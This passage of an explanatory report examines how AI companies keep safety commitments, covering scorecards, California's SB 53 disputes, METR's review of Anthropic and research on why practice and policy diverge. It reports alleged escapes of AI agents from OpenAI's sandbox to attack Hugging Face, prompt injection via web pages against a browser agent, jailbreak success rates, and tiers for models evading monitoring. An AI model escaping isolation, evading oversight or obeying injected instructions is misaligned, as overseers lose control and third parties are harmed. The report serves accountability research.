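| "limiting access to model weights to those whose job function requires it" | 0 | Its safety framework discusses managing access, but not specifically access to the weights |

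Anthropic scored two points out of three, or 67%, the same as OpenAI and Microsoft. One of its points came from its safety framework, which consists largely of promises. The researchers therefore used one set of promises as evidence that the company had kept another, and they could not check whether the insider programme caught anyone.

The average score for this commitment was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. The paper also gives an average of 22.9%, because its results table awards all three points to Palantir, a data-analysis company that the text lists among the 11 with zero. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy, which barely changes the overall average of 53% but moves Palantir from the bottom score on this commitment to the top.

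Some commitments did not apply to every company that signed them. For example, Anthropic received all four points for the commitment to label AI-generated audio and images because its models produced neither. Other companies also got full marks this way, which helped raise the average for that commitment to 92%. Without the four indicators for this commitment, Anthropic's overall score would fall from 80% to 77%.

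Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363 (76%), and the whole team settled the other 117 by discussion. Much of the disagreement came from vague wording, such as the promise to "protect children". If each scorer awarded points about 53% of the time, they would have agreed on about half the scores by chance, so kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is only about 0.5. OpenAI finished one point ahead of Anthropic, so the order of the top two could easily have been different.

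Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that works on AI safety, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other companies. Joining the Forum was enough to earn two of the 30 points, which explains part of this gap. But two points are worth less than seven percentage points, so most of the gap must have other causes.

### What a zero means

A zero in this study means the researchers did not find enough public evidence that the company kept its promise. The company may have broken the promise, kept it without saying so publicly, or published evidence that the researchers missed or judged too vague. Adobe, for example, tested its image generator internally but got no point for internal testing because it was unclear which risks the tests covered. Amazon got no point for detecting insider threats because the researchers found nothing specific to its Nova models, though Amazon could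 have a company-wide programme.

Companies can also have security reasons for silence, since details of how a developer stores a model's weights and monitors its staff could help someone steal them. Wang and colleagues accept this, but they point out that each of the three points on model weights went to at least one company. A company can presumably confirm that it has an insider-threat programme without describing how it works. This is a good argument for publishing more, but a score of zero still isn't evidence of poor security.

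As with New York's hiring law, it can also be unclear whether a promise applied. The version that seven companies signed in July 2023 covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, while the version signed by others in September covered any model more powerful than the company's own best one. The researchers scored each company on its leading model at the end of 2024.

A company's silence comes closest to a broken promise under the commitment on public reporting, because that is the only commitment in which the companies promised to publish information. OpenAI, which had the highest overall score, missed two of the seven points for that commitment. The researchers did not find that it had reported its leading model's significant limitations or suitable uses. If their search was thorough, those two zeros are better evidence of a broken promise than all the zeros on model weights.

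A company could earn a point for helpful steps even if its other actions worked against the commitment, so a point doesn't prove good conduct. Meta, for example, earned the point on protecting children by working with two child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

### Grading the promises themselves

Stelling and colleagues, who work at the non-profit SaferAI, assessed how good companies' safety promises were, not whether the companies had kept them. They scored 12 companies' safety frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion is whether the framework states the most risk the company will accept, for example as a number of deaths or an amount of economic damage. Firm wording such as "we will" scores higher than "we may consider".

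Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere scored lowest with 8%. A company that copied its competitors' best answer to each criterion would score 54%.

These figures compare Anthropic's framework with a deliberately demanding ideal, so they don't mean that Anthropic keeps a third of its promises. The researchers acknowledge that AI companies have had much less time to develop such practices than airlines or nuclear plants. Anthropic's score is for its May 2025 framework, which it has since replaced with one that contains a weaker promise to pause.

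A zero is much easier to interpret here than in the White House study, because the researchers were grading the text of the frameworks and had all of it. Seven of the 12 frameworks scored zero on internal audit, which means they don't mention it, but those companies may still have internal auditors.

The method barely measures whether a promise is useful in practice. A company could earn marks for setting a danger threshold too high for any model to reach, and it wouldn't lose marks for ignoring its framework. The paper notes that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, despite having committed to share its test results.

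The choice of companies affects the result too. The study leaves out six companies, including Mistral, that had promised at the Seoul summit to publish frameworks but had not done so. If each had received a zero, the median would have fallen from 18% to 13.5%. SaferAI had also helped write the framework of G42, which came third with 24%. The paper discloses this and publishes the reasoning behind every score so that readers can check for favouritism.

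### The AI Safety Index

For its Summer 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 on nine companies and arranged it under 37 indicators in six areas. The evidence included company documents, news reports, results from public safety benchmarks and answers to the institute's survey. Seven outside experts graded the companies, although not every expert graded every area. The institute averaged their grades in each area, then averaged the six area grades to get an overall grade. The table shows the overall grades and the grades for three of the six areas.

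| | Overall | Safety frameworks | Information sharing | Current harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B− | B+ | B− |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | B− | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | B− | C |
| Meta | D+ | C− | D+ | D− |
| Z.ai | D− | D− | D | C− |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | D | C− |
| xAI | F | D | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F | D− | D− |
| Mistral | F | F | D− | F |

One passage in the index gives OpenAI a C+ overall, but its score was 2.28 and a C+ starts at 2.3.

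The three areas in the table correspond roughly to promises, disclosure and behaviour. A company's grades can differ between them, which its overall grade doesn't show. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, two Chinese developers, had published no safety framework, but both did better than Meta on current harms.

The correspondence is rough, though. Only four of the nine indicators for current harms are sets of benchmark tests. The others include watermarking, military work and the company's record of serious incidents. One expert criticised Meta over a $375 million jury finding on child safety. Under information sharing, the institute counts whether a company answered its survey and whether it endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. A company could publish everything about its models and still score lower here because it opposes the ban.

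Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential. Readers therefore can't tell how far the experts agreed or whether one harsh grader lowered a company's grade. The institute also says that it can't verify companies' claims and has to assume that their official reports are true.

Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the index penalises companies like itself that release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Customers can adapt such a model and, in Mistral's words, "build in the specific safety controls their context requires". The company also argued that letting outsiders examine models is a check on the power of a few developers.

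The objection has some merit. One indicator measures whether a company stops customers from removing a model's safeguards through further training, which a developer can hardly do once it has released the weights. A benchmark may also miss controls that a customer adds later, although a customer who adds none gets the model as it is. But a company that releases weights can still publish a safety framework or answer a survey, and Mistral did neither. Wan and colleagues class Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek, like Mistral, as developers of open models, and all three scored higher than Mistral on the index.

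### Missing test results for AI agents

Many AI products are agents that one company builds on top of another company's model. Staufer and colleagues collected public information on 30 of them up to the end of 2025, with 45 entries for each agent. Eight of the 45 entries concerned safety, and 135 of the 240 safety entries across all agents (56%) were empty. The researchers found no results from the developer's own safety tests for 25 agents, and no information about testing by outsiders for 23.

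Only four agents had their own system card. Staufer argues in the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* that many developers publish safety information about the underlying language model but little or none about the agent itself. Testing the model alone can miss dangers that arise when an agent acts. For example, an agent may follow instructions that someone has hidden on a web page it visits. In 2025, security researchers found weaknesses of this kind in Comet, Perplexity's browser agent. Perplexity had published research on preventing such attacks, but Staufer and colleagues found no safety evaluation of Comet itself.

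The index handles missing evidence better than most scorecards. It distinguishes "None found", which means that the researchers found no public information, from "None", which means that they confirmed that something doesn't exist. The researchers also gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but received substantive comments on only four of the 30 agents. A company that had published its test results could easily have pointed them out, so the lack of corrections makes it somewhat more likely that the gaps are real, although some companies may have ignored the email.

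A full set of entries doesn't mean an agent is safe. Anthropic's Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight safety entries, and it was one of eight agents with known security incidents or concerns. One of the safety entries is the record of known incidents, so an incident can make an agent look better documented. Manus, which tied for last with one entry filled, also had known incidents, which may well account for that entry.

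Staufer and colleagues did not test any agents. Gray Swan, an AI security company, tests models and had published results for 78 of them by late November 2026. In one benchmark, it tries to get past a model's safeguards to obtain help with chemical weapons. Its attempts succeeded 1.4% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If each attempt were independent, an attacker would need about 50 tries for an even chance of success against the OpenAI model and about 12 against Google's. Attackers can learn from their failures, so they could need fewer tries.

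Results like these are better evidence about a model's safeguards than anything in a framework. But showing that OpenAI or Google had kept a promise would require a promised success rate to compare the results with. Gray Swan keeps its test questions private to keep them out of training data, which also makes it harder for outsiders to judge their quality.

### The same company on different scorecards

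The table compares companies that appear on at least two of the scorecards. A dash means that the researchers did not assess the company.

| | White House commitments (evidence to December 2024) | Text of safety framework (2025) | AI Safety Index (evidence to June 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | C |
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | C+ |
| Google | 77% | 20% | C |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% | – |
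| Meta | 67% | 21% | D+ |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% | – |
| Cohere | 43% | 8% | – |
| xAI | – | 16% | F |

OpenAI's scores of 83% and 33% are compatible because Wang and colleagues awarded a point for the minimum evidence they thought the public should expect, whereas Stelling and colleagues compared the framework with the best practice of much older industries. People could quote the 83% to praise OpenAI or the 33% to criticise it.

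Google scores higher than Meta in the White House study and the Safety Index, but its lead disappears when only the text of their frameworks is scored. Google is then one point behind, though a difference that small means little because the scoring depends so much on judgment. According to Stelling and colleagues, Meta's framework sets out more explicit scenarios of how its models could cause a catastrophe and more detailed plans for monitoring them after release. Google's framework relies more on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". Other scorecards give credit for published safety research and model cards, which helps Google.

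xAI's framework came second only to Meta's on describing how its models could cause harm. But xAI tied for last in the transparency index, with 14 points out of 100, and failed the Safety Index. Its framework describes risks in more detail than most, while the company publishes very little about its models.

IBM, by contrast, scored 95 in the transparency index, the highest in that index's history, but only 53% in the White House study, where it received no points for testing its models for dangerous behaviour or protecting their weights. The transparency index includes many questions about training data and computing power, which the White House commitments barely cover. IBM also submitted its own report for the transparency index, whereas Wang and colleagues had to find the evidence for the White House study themselves. Wan and colleagues found that companies which prepared their own reports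 for the index scored considerably higher.

Comparing one scorecard's results over time can be just as difficult. The average score in the transparency index fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, but Wan and colleagues had changed many of the questions and some of the companies. Part of the decline came from companies disclosing less. AI21 Labs, for instance, published its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

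OpenAI and Anthropic take the top two places in every column of the table, but the scorecards overlap, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks. The Future of Life Institute had its own experts grade safety frameworks, but it used SaferAI's indicators and drew on SaferAI's evidence. Two of the White House study's researchers also worked on the transparency index, and the study's scoring is modelled on the index. All of these groups also rely heavily on what the companies publish about themselves, so a misleading system card could raise a company's score on several scorecards at once.

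## What happens when specific safety promises are checked?

Watchdogs, regulators and outside evaluators have examined a few promises more closely than scorecards, which cover many promises briefly. Some of those promises are now legally binding. California's SB 53, for example, requires the largest AI developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, with a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

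SB 53 lets each company decide most of what its framework contains. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues explain why in *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. AI companies hold much of the technical expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies can verify their claims. According to the report, California still has choices to make, including how detailed a framework should be.

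### OpenAI's missing risk tiers

OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, to comply with SB 53 and European rules. It covers four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, weapons (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), harmful manipulation of people, and loss of control over a model. OpenAI sorts models into tiers by how dangerous their abilities are. The table shortens OpenAI's descriptions of the loss-of-control tiers.

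| Tier | What the model can do |
|---|---|
| 1 | Completes complex tasks reliably but falls short of human experts, and deceives people only in narrow, heavily prompted tests |
| 2 | Roughly matches a human expert on long, complex tasks, and can reliably avoid detection in a variety of tests |
| 3 | Outperforms the best experts on most complex projects, and can act so stealthily that monitoring can't rule out that it is evading control |

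The Midas Project looked for these tiers in the system cards for OpenAI's next three major releases: a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. It found none, and accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times. Nolan and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, report that OpenAI had assessed the models under an older policy, its Preparedness Framework. Under that policy, OpenAI gave Astra the highest rating for cyberattacks, "critical". But according to the Midas Project, the policy includes no assessment of loss of control.

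OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it had complied. It called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach and said the newer document explains how its practices fit specific legal requirements.

Anyone can confirm that the tiers are missing, but whether their absence breaks the law depends on what OpenAI promised. Nolan and Forlini's summary overstates how firm that promise is.

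| | Nolan and Forlini's summary | OpenAI's framework |
|---|---|---|
| Categories | Each model gets a tier in all four | Only three have tiers, and the approach to manipulation "remains exploratory" |
| Use of tiers | For each new model | "where appropriate and practicable" |
| Safeguards | Different ones for each tier | "appropriate" ones for the model, with no list for each tier |

OpenAI wrote that it would publish "details of these assessments" in system cards or other reports, but it didn't promise to publish the tiers themselves. Its staff could have assigned a tier to every model and kept the results private.

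The complaint is strongest on loss of control. A reader can guess Astra's tier for cyberattacks, because OpenAI's "critical" rating resembles tier 3. Loss of control has no such rating. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has an alignment section that includes tests of whether the model tries to game its oversight, and OpenAI could argue that these are the promised details. But a reader still can't tell from them which tier the company chose, or whether it chose one.

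The Midas Project can accuse OpenAI of breaking the law but can't enforce it. If a court counted each release as one violation, the maximum penalty would be $3 million. Gallagher, who writes for the Midas Project, put OpenAI's value at $730 billion earlier in 2026. California sued OpenAI in November, but the title page of its complaint cites other laws.

OpenAI kept a simpler promise about the same model. Shortly before the release, it said the system card would give more details of its safety, security and alignment tests at launch. This promise was easy to keep, since "more details" could mean almost any amount, and the card came out with the model on 3 September. Six days later, OpenAI revised the alignment section to explain which tests it had built after training, and added that a lack of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable. A public change log records these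 revisions.

### Disputes over wording

OpenAI had already faced a similar dispute in February over GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it had rated "High" for cyber capability. The Midas Project argued that under the Preparedness Framework this rating required safeguards against misalignment, meaning a model acting against people's intentions. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI called its own wording "ambiguous". The company said it needed the safeguards only if the model could also work independently for long periods, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not do.

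According to Gallagher, OpenAI also says it has no robust way to measure that ability. This weakens its defence, because the company excused itself from the safeguards based on something it can't measure well. The AI commentators Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler concluded that the wording was clear. Nobody outside the company had the authority to settle the question before the release.

Google had promised new evaluations whenever an update brought "a material increase in performance". On 12 February it updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode for its Gemini 3 model. The new version scored 84.6% on a reasoning benchmark, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google told the Midas Project that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied, then added that it had done further safety tests. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that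 the updated Deep Think had already been running on Gemini 3.1 Pro. If so, Google cited the wrong evaluation for a week, though it may still have tested the right model internally.

Even a numerical promise can leave room for dispute. xAI promised not to deploy any model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. One week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9%, and said the limit didn't apply to models designed for coding. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%. (Gallagher calls this an "honesty rate", but it can be compared with the limit only if it is a rate of lying.) On a test of 1,000 questions, that score has a margin of error of about three percentage points, so the model's true rate could easily be above the limit. The promise would have been much easier to check if xAI had specified which models it covered and how to treat a borderline score.

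### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over how it tests unreleased models. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition law and a public nuisance provision. The state still has to prove its allegations about OpenAI's conduct.

In its complaint, the state alleges that in July hundreds of AI agents running on experimental models escaped OpenAI's research environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, for about two and a half days. It alleges that OpenAI had deliberately removed safeguards from the models and had missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents were getting out. The state also alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing and has refused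 to give investigators detailed information.

In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI acknowledges that models with reduced safeguards got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of its own research infrastructure and of Hugging Face's systems. It says that it had reduced the safeguards to test the models' cyber abilities fully, and that the agents had no instructions to target Hugging Face.

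The state's claim that OpenAI misled the public is harder to assess. Two months before the attack, OpenAI wrote in its framework that "Model execution is sandboxed, with restricted egress by default", meaning that models run in an isolated environment with limits on outgoing connections. If OpenAI's account is right, the isolation existed and the agents defeated it, so the sentence could have been accurate when published. The state alleges that OpenAI continued despite evidence that its safeguards couldn't contain the models. The company's internal records from before July would be the best evidence on this point.

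It is also unclear how far the framework applied to the experimental models. OpenAI wrote that its risk procedures cover models it has released and, "in some cases", models it uses internally.

OpenAI has met at least one of its obligations to the same attorney general. In October 2025 it agreed to conditions for its restructuring, including that it appoint, within a year, a director who would sit only on its nonprofit's board. *OpenAI Report Card*, a website by critics of the company, confirms that OpenAI did so in September 2026 by appointing Paul Christiano, who has a background in AI safety. The critics object that only two of the nonprofit's 11 directors are now independent of the for-profit board, which is a reasonable criticism of the agreement's terms.

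### What METR found inside Anthropic

Some claims can be checked only from inside a company. In August 2026, about six months after its first risk report, Anthropic published its second, on the schedule set by its safety policy. According to ai.rud.is (*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026), the company disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier, a program that screens for dangerous material. The gap concerned chemical and biological risks. Someone who read only the policy would have assumed that the safeguard was working.

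The August report also addressed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, which matters because the policy has special rules for models that could compress two years of AI progress into one. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic said publicly that the speed-up was significant but had not yet doubled the pace of its work.

METR, a Berkeley non-profit that evaluates AI models, read a private version. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less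 than two".

The public statement would have been true whether the factor was 1.97 or 1.2, so it understated how close Anthropic was to the line. It also left out the company's own view that it might have crossed it. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

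METR also made its own estimate of how fast Anthropic's models were improving. From 12 August to 29 October, it examined internal data, including benchmark scores for unreleased models and figures on computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. Its main measure was Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. The table compares the rate of improvement since October 2025 with the rate from March 2024 to October 2025.

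| Basis of the estimate | Times the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of the index | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing it | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Including other developers' models | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

*METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports METR's guess that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, and progress on more open-ended work could be slower.

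This estimate doesn't by itself show that the August statement was wrong. Anthropic was comparing its research with what it would have achieved without AI, whereas METR compared the models' recent progress, up to October, with their earlier progress. METR's reading of the private report is much better evidence of what Anthropic knew in August.

Inside access also helped METR avoid relying on employees' impressions. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR gave this little weight, since someone who sets up an experiment in an hour may still have to wait days for the result. In an earlier review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) found that the company had not adequately supported its conclusion about automated research, partly because the staff survey it relied on was small and its questions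 were too coarse.

Readers can check only part of METR's work. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions and to tell readers when a finding depended on redacted evidence. According to Brinsa, METR acknowledged that readers have to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

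Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who serves as its Responsible Scaling Officer, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check, but defended them as protecting commercially sensitive details that could help other labs go faster. Both points are reasonable, but the redactions also prevent outsiders from judging whether METR read the evidence correctly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the redactions cover the analysis of what might slow further acceleration, and supports a proposal for Congress to subpoena Anthropic.

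METR took no payment from Anthropic apart from free use of its models, and Brinsa reports that METR kept sole control of its methods and conclusions. Anthropic could refuse individual requests for data. METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models, so it relied on scores it had not measured itself.

A review without redactions isn't necessarily more thorough. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed another part of the August report for METR. Anthropic could have vetoed that review but removed nothing from it. The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report, so they saw far less sensitive material than their colleagues did for the November assessment.

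### Labels and protections for minors

Promises about everyday products are easier for outsiders to test. OpenAI, for instance, says that GPT-6 Astra applies age-appropriate limits "more consistently" for users under 18 than an earlier model did. A tester could check this by creating accounts with a stated age of 15 and holding the same 1,000 conversations with each model on subjects where the limits should apply. The tester would also need adult accounts to see whether the stated age made a difference.

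If the older model kept to the limits in 900 of 1,000 conversations and the newer one in 950, OpenAI's claim would be true and failures would have halved, but one conversation in 20 would still fail. A parent might reasonably want to know that figure too. The test also wouldn't show what happens when a child claims to be an adult, which depends on how well the company checks or estimates age.

Promises to label AI-made images and videos are more complicated because they can involve several companies. A developer may promise to watermark every image its software makes, while a social media site promises to show users a label. In an invented example, a tester makes 500 images and posts them all.

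| | Images | Share of all 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Had a watermark when made | 450 | 90% |
| Had a readable watermark after posting | 300 | 60% |
| Appeared with a label on the site | 100 | 20% |

The developer kept its promise for 90% of the images. The site labelled 20% of them, or 33% of those with a watermark it could read, which may be all it promised to label. Someone could call any of these figures "the labelling rate", so a study needs to specify whose promise it is testing. It should also include ordinary photographs, because otherwise a site that labelled every image as AI-made would get a perfect score.

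### What the Illinois audits will make visible

Illinois will require yearly audits from 2028, which could settle some of the disputes that outsiders can't. An auditor with access to OpenAI's records could find out whether staff had assigned Astra a tier for loss of control, and when. An auditor at Google could confirm which model Deep Think ran on and which tests the company had done.

Vague wording will still make promises hard to audit. An auditor may find that OpenAI assigned no tier and then have to decide whether assigning one was "appropriate and practicable". Companies also have a reason to keep their wording vague, since precise promises are easier to enforce against them.

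Yearly audits will often come too late to affect a release. OpenAI released the three models in the Midas Project's complaint within about four months. A framework can also change between audits, so auditors will need to know which version applied on each release date. OpenAI allows itself 30 days to publish a material change to its framework, so it could release a model during that time under rules the public hasn't seen.

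The audits also won't show whether a company's rules are strict enough. Gallagher thinks Anthropic would probably pass an audit against the thin framework it published for SB 53. Gallagher prefers the way financial auditing works, where a separate body writes the accounting standards and a federal regulator oversees that body. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who has since joined OpenAI, has argued that AI is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards. Gallagher partly agrees, and points to a proposal by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark in which the government would set outcomes and license private bodies to work out how to achieve them.

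## Why do practice and promises come apart?

If an audit finds that a company skipped a safety test it had promised, the right remedy depends on the reason. A fine might deter a company that never meant to run the test, but it would do little to help engineers who couldn't work out what the promise required. For each of six common explanations, the table lists the evidence to expect and the change that should help if the explanation is right.

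| Explanation | What an investigator would expect to find | What should narrow the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate ethics washing | Records showing that leaders never meant to keep the promise | Publicity or penalties |
| Decoupling | A policy that staff ignore, or follow without any effect on its goal | Checks on daily work and results |
| Ethics staff lack authority or time | Staff who found a problem but could not delay the launch | Power over launches, and more staff |
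| Vague principles | Teams that read the same promise differently | Definitions and thresholds |
| Purchased systems | Worse compliance on bought systems than on those built in-house | Contracts that let buyers run tests |
| Competition | Promised work cut short when a rival is about to release a product | Rules that bind every competitor |

The explanations overlap. Ethics washing concerns a company's motive, while decoupling is a pattern that any of the other causes could produce. A company might also choose vague wording on purpose.

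### Policies without practice, and practice without results

**Decoupling** is the separation of an organisation's formal policies from its daily work, or of that work from its stated goals. The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan described it in 1977, arguing that organisations adopt many policies because outsiders expect them to, and gain legitimacy by doing so. If a policy gets in the way of daily work, managers can keep both by not checking closely what staff do. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of school principals who introduce a new policy but are not usually in the classroom to see whether teachers follow it. This can happen without anyone lying, and Meyer and Rowan thought such organisations depended on people assuming that their colleagues were acting in good faith.

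*From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (Bromley and Powell, 2012) distinguishes two forms of decoupling. In policy–practice decoupling, staff do not follow the policy. Staff in some parts of AstraZeneca, for instance, had never heard of the company's AI ethics requirements. In means–ends decoupling, staff follow the policy, but it does little to achieve its goal. HireVue's old rule of sending very short video answers to a human reviewer may be an example, since there is no published evidence that it made anyone's score fairer.

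A process audit can detect the first form but can easily miss the second, which usually takes an outcome audit to find.

Bromley and Powell argue that means–ends decoupling, in which organisations carry out policies that have little connection to their intended results, has become the more common form. Ali and colleagues explain that it is likely in AI ethics because a company that ignores its own policy now looks dishonest, but outsiders struggle to measure whether a policy works. Bromley and Powell also warn that such organisations grow more complex, keep reforming themselves and divert resources from their main goals. An AI company might, for example, keep adding committees because nobody can tell whether the existing ones help.

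Decoupling can come from inability as well as unwillingness. In *Decoupling revisited*, Bromley, Hwang and Powell (2012) studied 200 nonprofits around San Francisco, 93 of which had a strategic plan or were writing their first. They attribute the failure to carry out some plans to a lack of "will or capacity". An AI team that skips a promised fairness test may not care about the result, or may have no data on applicants' race.

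Decoupling is easier to identify when a promise involves money. Westphal and Zajac, in *Explaining Institutional Decoupling*, followed large US companies that announced programmes to buy back their own shares in the late 1980s and early 1990s. Some bought the shares, while others left the programmes largely symbolic. Researchers could compare each announcement with what the company spent. AI ethics promises rarely come with a comparable figure.

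### What ethics staff say

Ali and colleagues looked for decoupling inside technology companies. They spent about 40 hours at talks, conferences and webinars in 2022, and Ali interviewed 25 people, 21 of whom worked on AI ethics. Most of them described their colleagues as agreeable and willing to help, but they ran into three obstacles.

- **Launch dates.** Product managers controlled the time and money, and often consulted ethics staff only after training a model, when changes could delay its release. A former ethics worker said that sometimes no vice-president was willing to defend the team for holding up a launch.
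- **Performance targets.** Companies rewarded teams for measures such as revenue or monthly users. One intern's team had to prove that leaving a harmful feature alone would cost more than restricting it. The intern never saw evidence strong enough to do that.
- **Reorganisations.** The same intern had three managers in three months. Ethics staff relied on personal relationships to get anything changed, and each reorganisation could break them.

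One director, who did not work on ethics, had never consulted the company's fairness team and said that fairness problems "rarely surface" in their part of the company. Academics had repeatedly criticised that part of the company for racial bias in its algorithms.

Another interviewee rarely said "fairness" or "ethics" to product teams, and instead offered to help them make a better product. Counting ethical terms in the company's internal documents would miss this work.

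Ali and colleagues think "ethics washing" is too simple a description, because ethics staff did win some changes, depending on whom they knew and who was willing to listen. Their evidence best fits a lack of authority, but it doesn't rule out ethics washing. If executives had deliberately created a powerless ethics team to impress the public, its members would report much the same obstacles. Ali and colleagues also suggest that the lack of support may reflect a role that was meant to be symbolic.

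### What interviews cannot establish

Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to get 25 interviews. Many refused because of confidentiality agreements or legal advice. Unhappy employees may have been more eager to talk or more afraid to, so it is hard to know which way the refusals skewed the results. The researchers also kept the companies anonymous to protect their sources, so nobody can compare an interviewee's account with that company's published promises. The interviews did not measure how any product affected people.

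The researchers also asked ten product managers they knew whether they had heard of an AI ethics team at their company. Only one of the six who replied had. This suggests that the teams were isolated, but six acquaintances are far too few to estimate how common the problem is.

*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics in Technology Companies* (2023), a policy brief based on the same interviews, reports that "relatively few" companies with AI principles have changed their operations significantly. That may be true, but 25 interviews can't establish it, because the interviewees were not a random sample of companies or of their staff.

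*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies, published from 2019 to August 2025, of people who build AI in industry. More than 120 of the studies mention that companies give ethics work lower priority than other AI development, and more than 100 report that the available guidance and tools are too abstract to apply.

These totals count studies, not companies, and may include brief mentions. At least 106 of the studies used interviews, but only three used contextual inquiry, in which researchers observe people at work, and only two ran controlled experiments. This many interview studies can show that a complaint is widespread among the kinds of people who agree to interviews, but not how much harm would have been avoided if managers had acted on it.

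Deng and colleagues also report progress. In the earlier studies, staff often tested for fairness on their own initiative. Since 2023, more studies have described dedicated jobs, in-house testing procedures and regular use of fairness software. At some companies, good documentation now counts towards an employee's performance targets. Researchers may have interviewed different kinds of companies in the later years, which would exaggerate the trend. One study avoided this problem by interviewing the same 26 people in 2020 and 2023. The interviewees thought the field was taking AI ethics more seriously, but their impressions don't measure what companies did.

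Five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft Research, and one of the four researchers behind the 25 interviews worked at Google. These ties may give them reasons to see progress, but both teams also report much that reflects badly on the industry.

### Evidence for the other explanations

Vague principles are hard to follow, even for staff who want to. Engineers who tried fairness software asked one of Ali's interviewees what score they needed: "Is it 80%? 85%?" Often there was no clear answer. Deng and colleagues describe a study in which many practitioners ran every fairness measure in a toolkit without understanding them, then picked some to justify their model. An auditor who checked only whether the tests had been run would have passed these practitioners.

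People with the same job may also understand the principles differently. For *Ethics Practices in AI Development*, Baldwin, Ghanavati and Woersdoerfer (2025) surveyed 414 people in 43 countries and found that familiarity with ethics principles varied more within job roles than between them. A company therefore can't assume that everyone in the same role knows what its principles mean.

When a company buys an AI system, the company and the developer may each lack information that the other has. Deng and colleagues explain that the developer of a general-purpose model may not see how customers use it, while a business that builds a product on the model may know little about the model's design. The business may also hold personal data that the developer needs to check for bias. AstraZeneca had a similar problem when an employee could not get one system's training data from an outside partner.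 These cases show that missing information is a real obstacle, but they don't show whether companies break more promises about systems they buy than about systems they build.

The evidence on competition is harder to interpret. Deng and colleagues found that start-ups struggled more than large companies to support ethics work, partly because they were trying to stay in business. But start-ups also have less money and fewer specialists, so competition may not be the main reason. Several leading developers have weakened their promises to pause and cite competitors in their policies to justify the change, but this doesn't establish that competition caused it. To test whether it did, researchers could record when each company cut back promised work and whether a rival had just released a product.

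### The companies' best case

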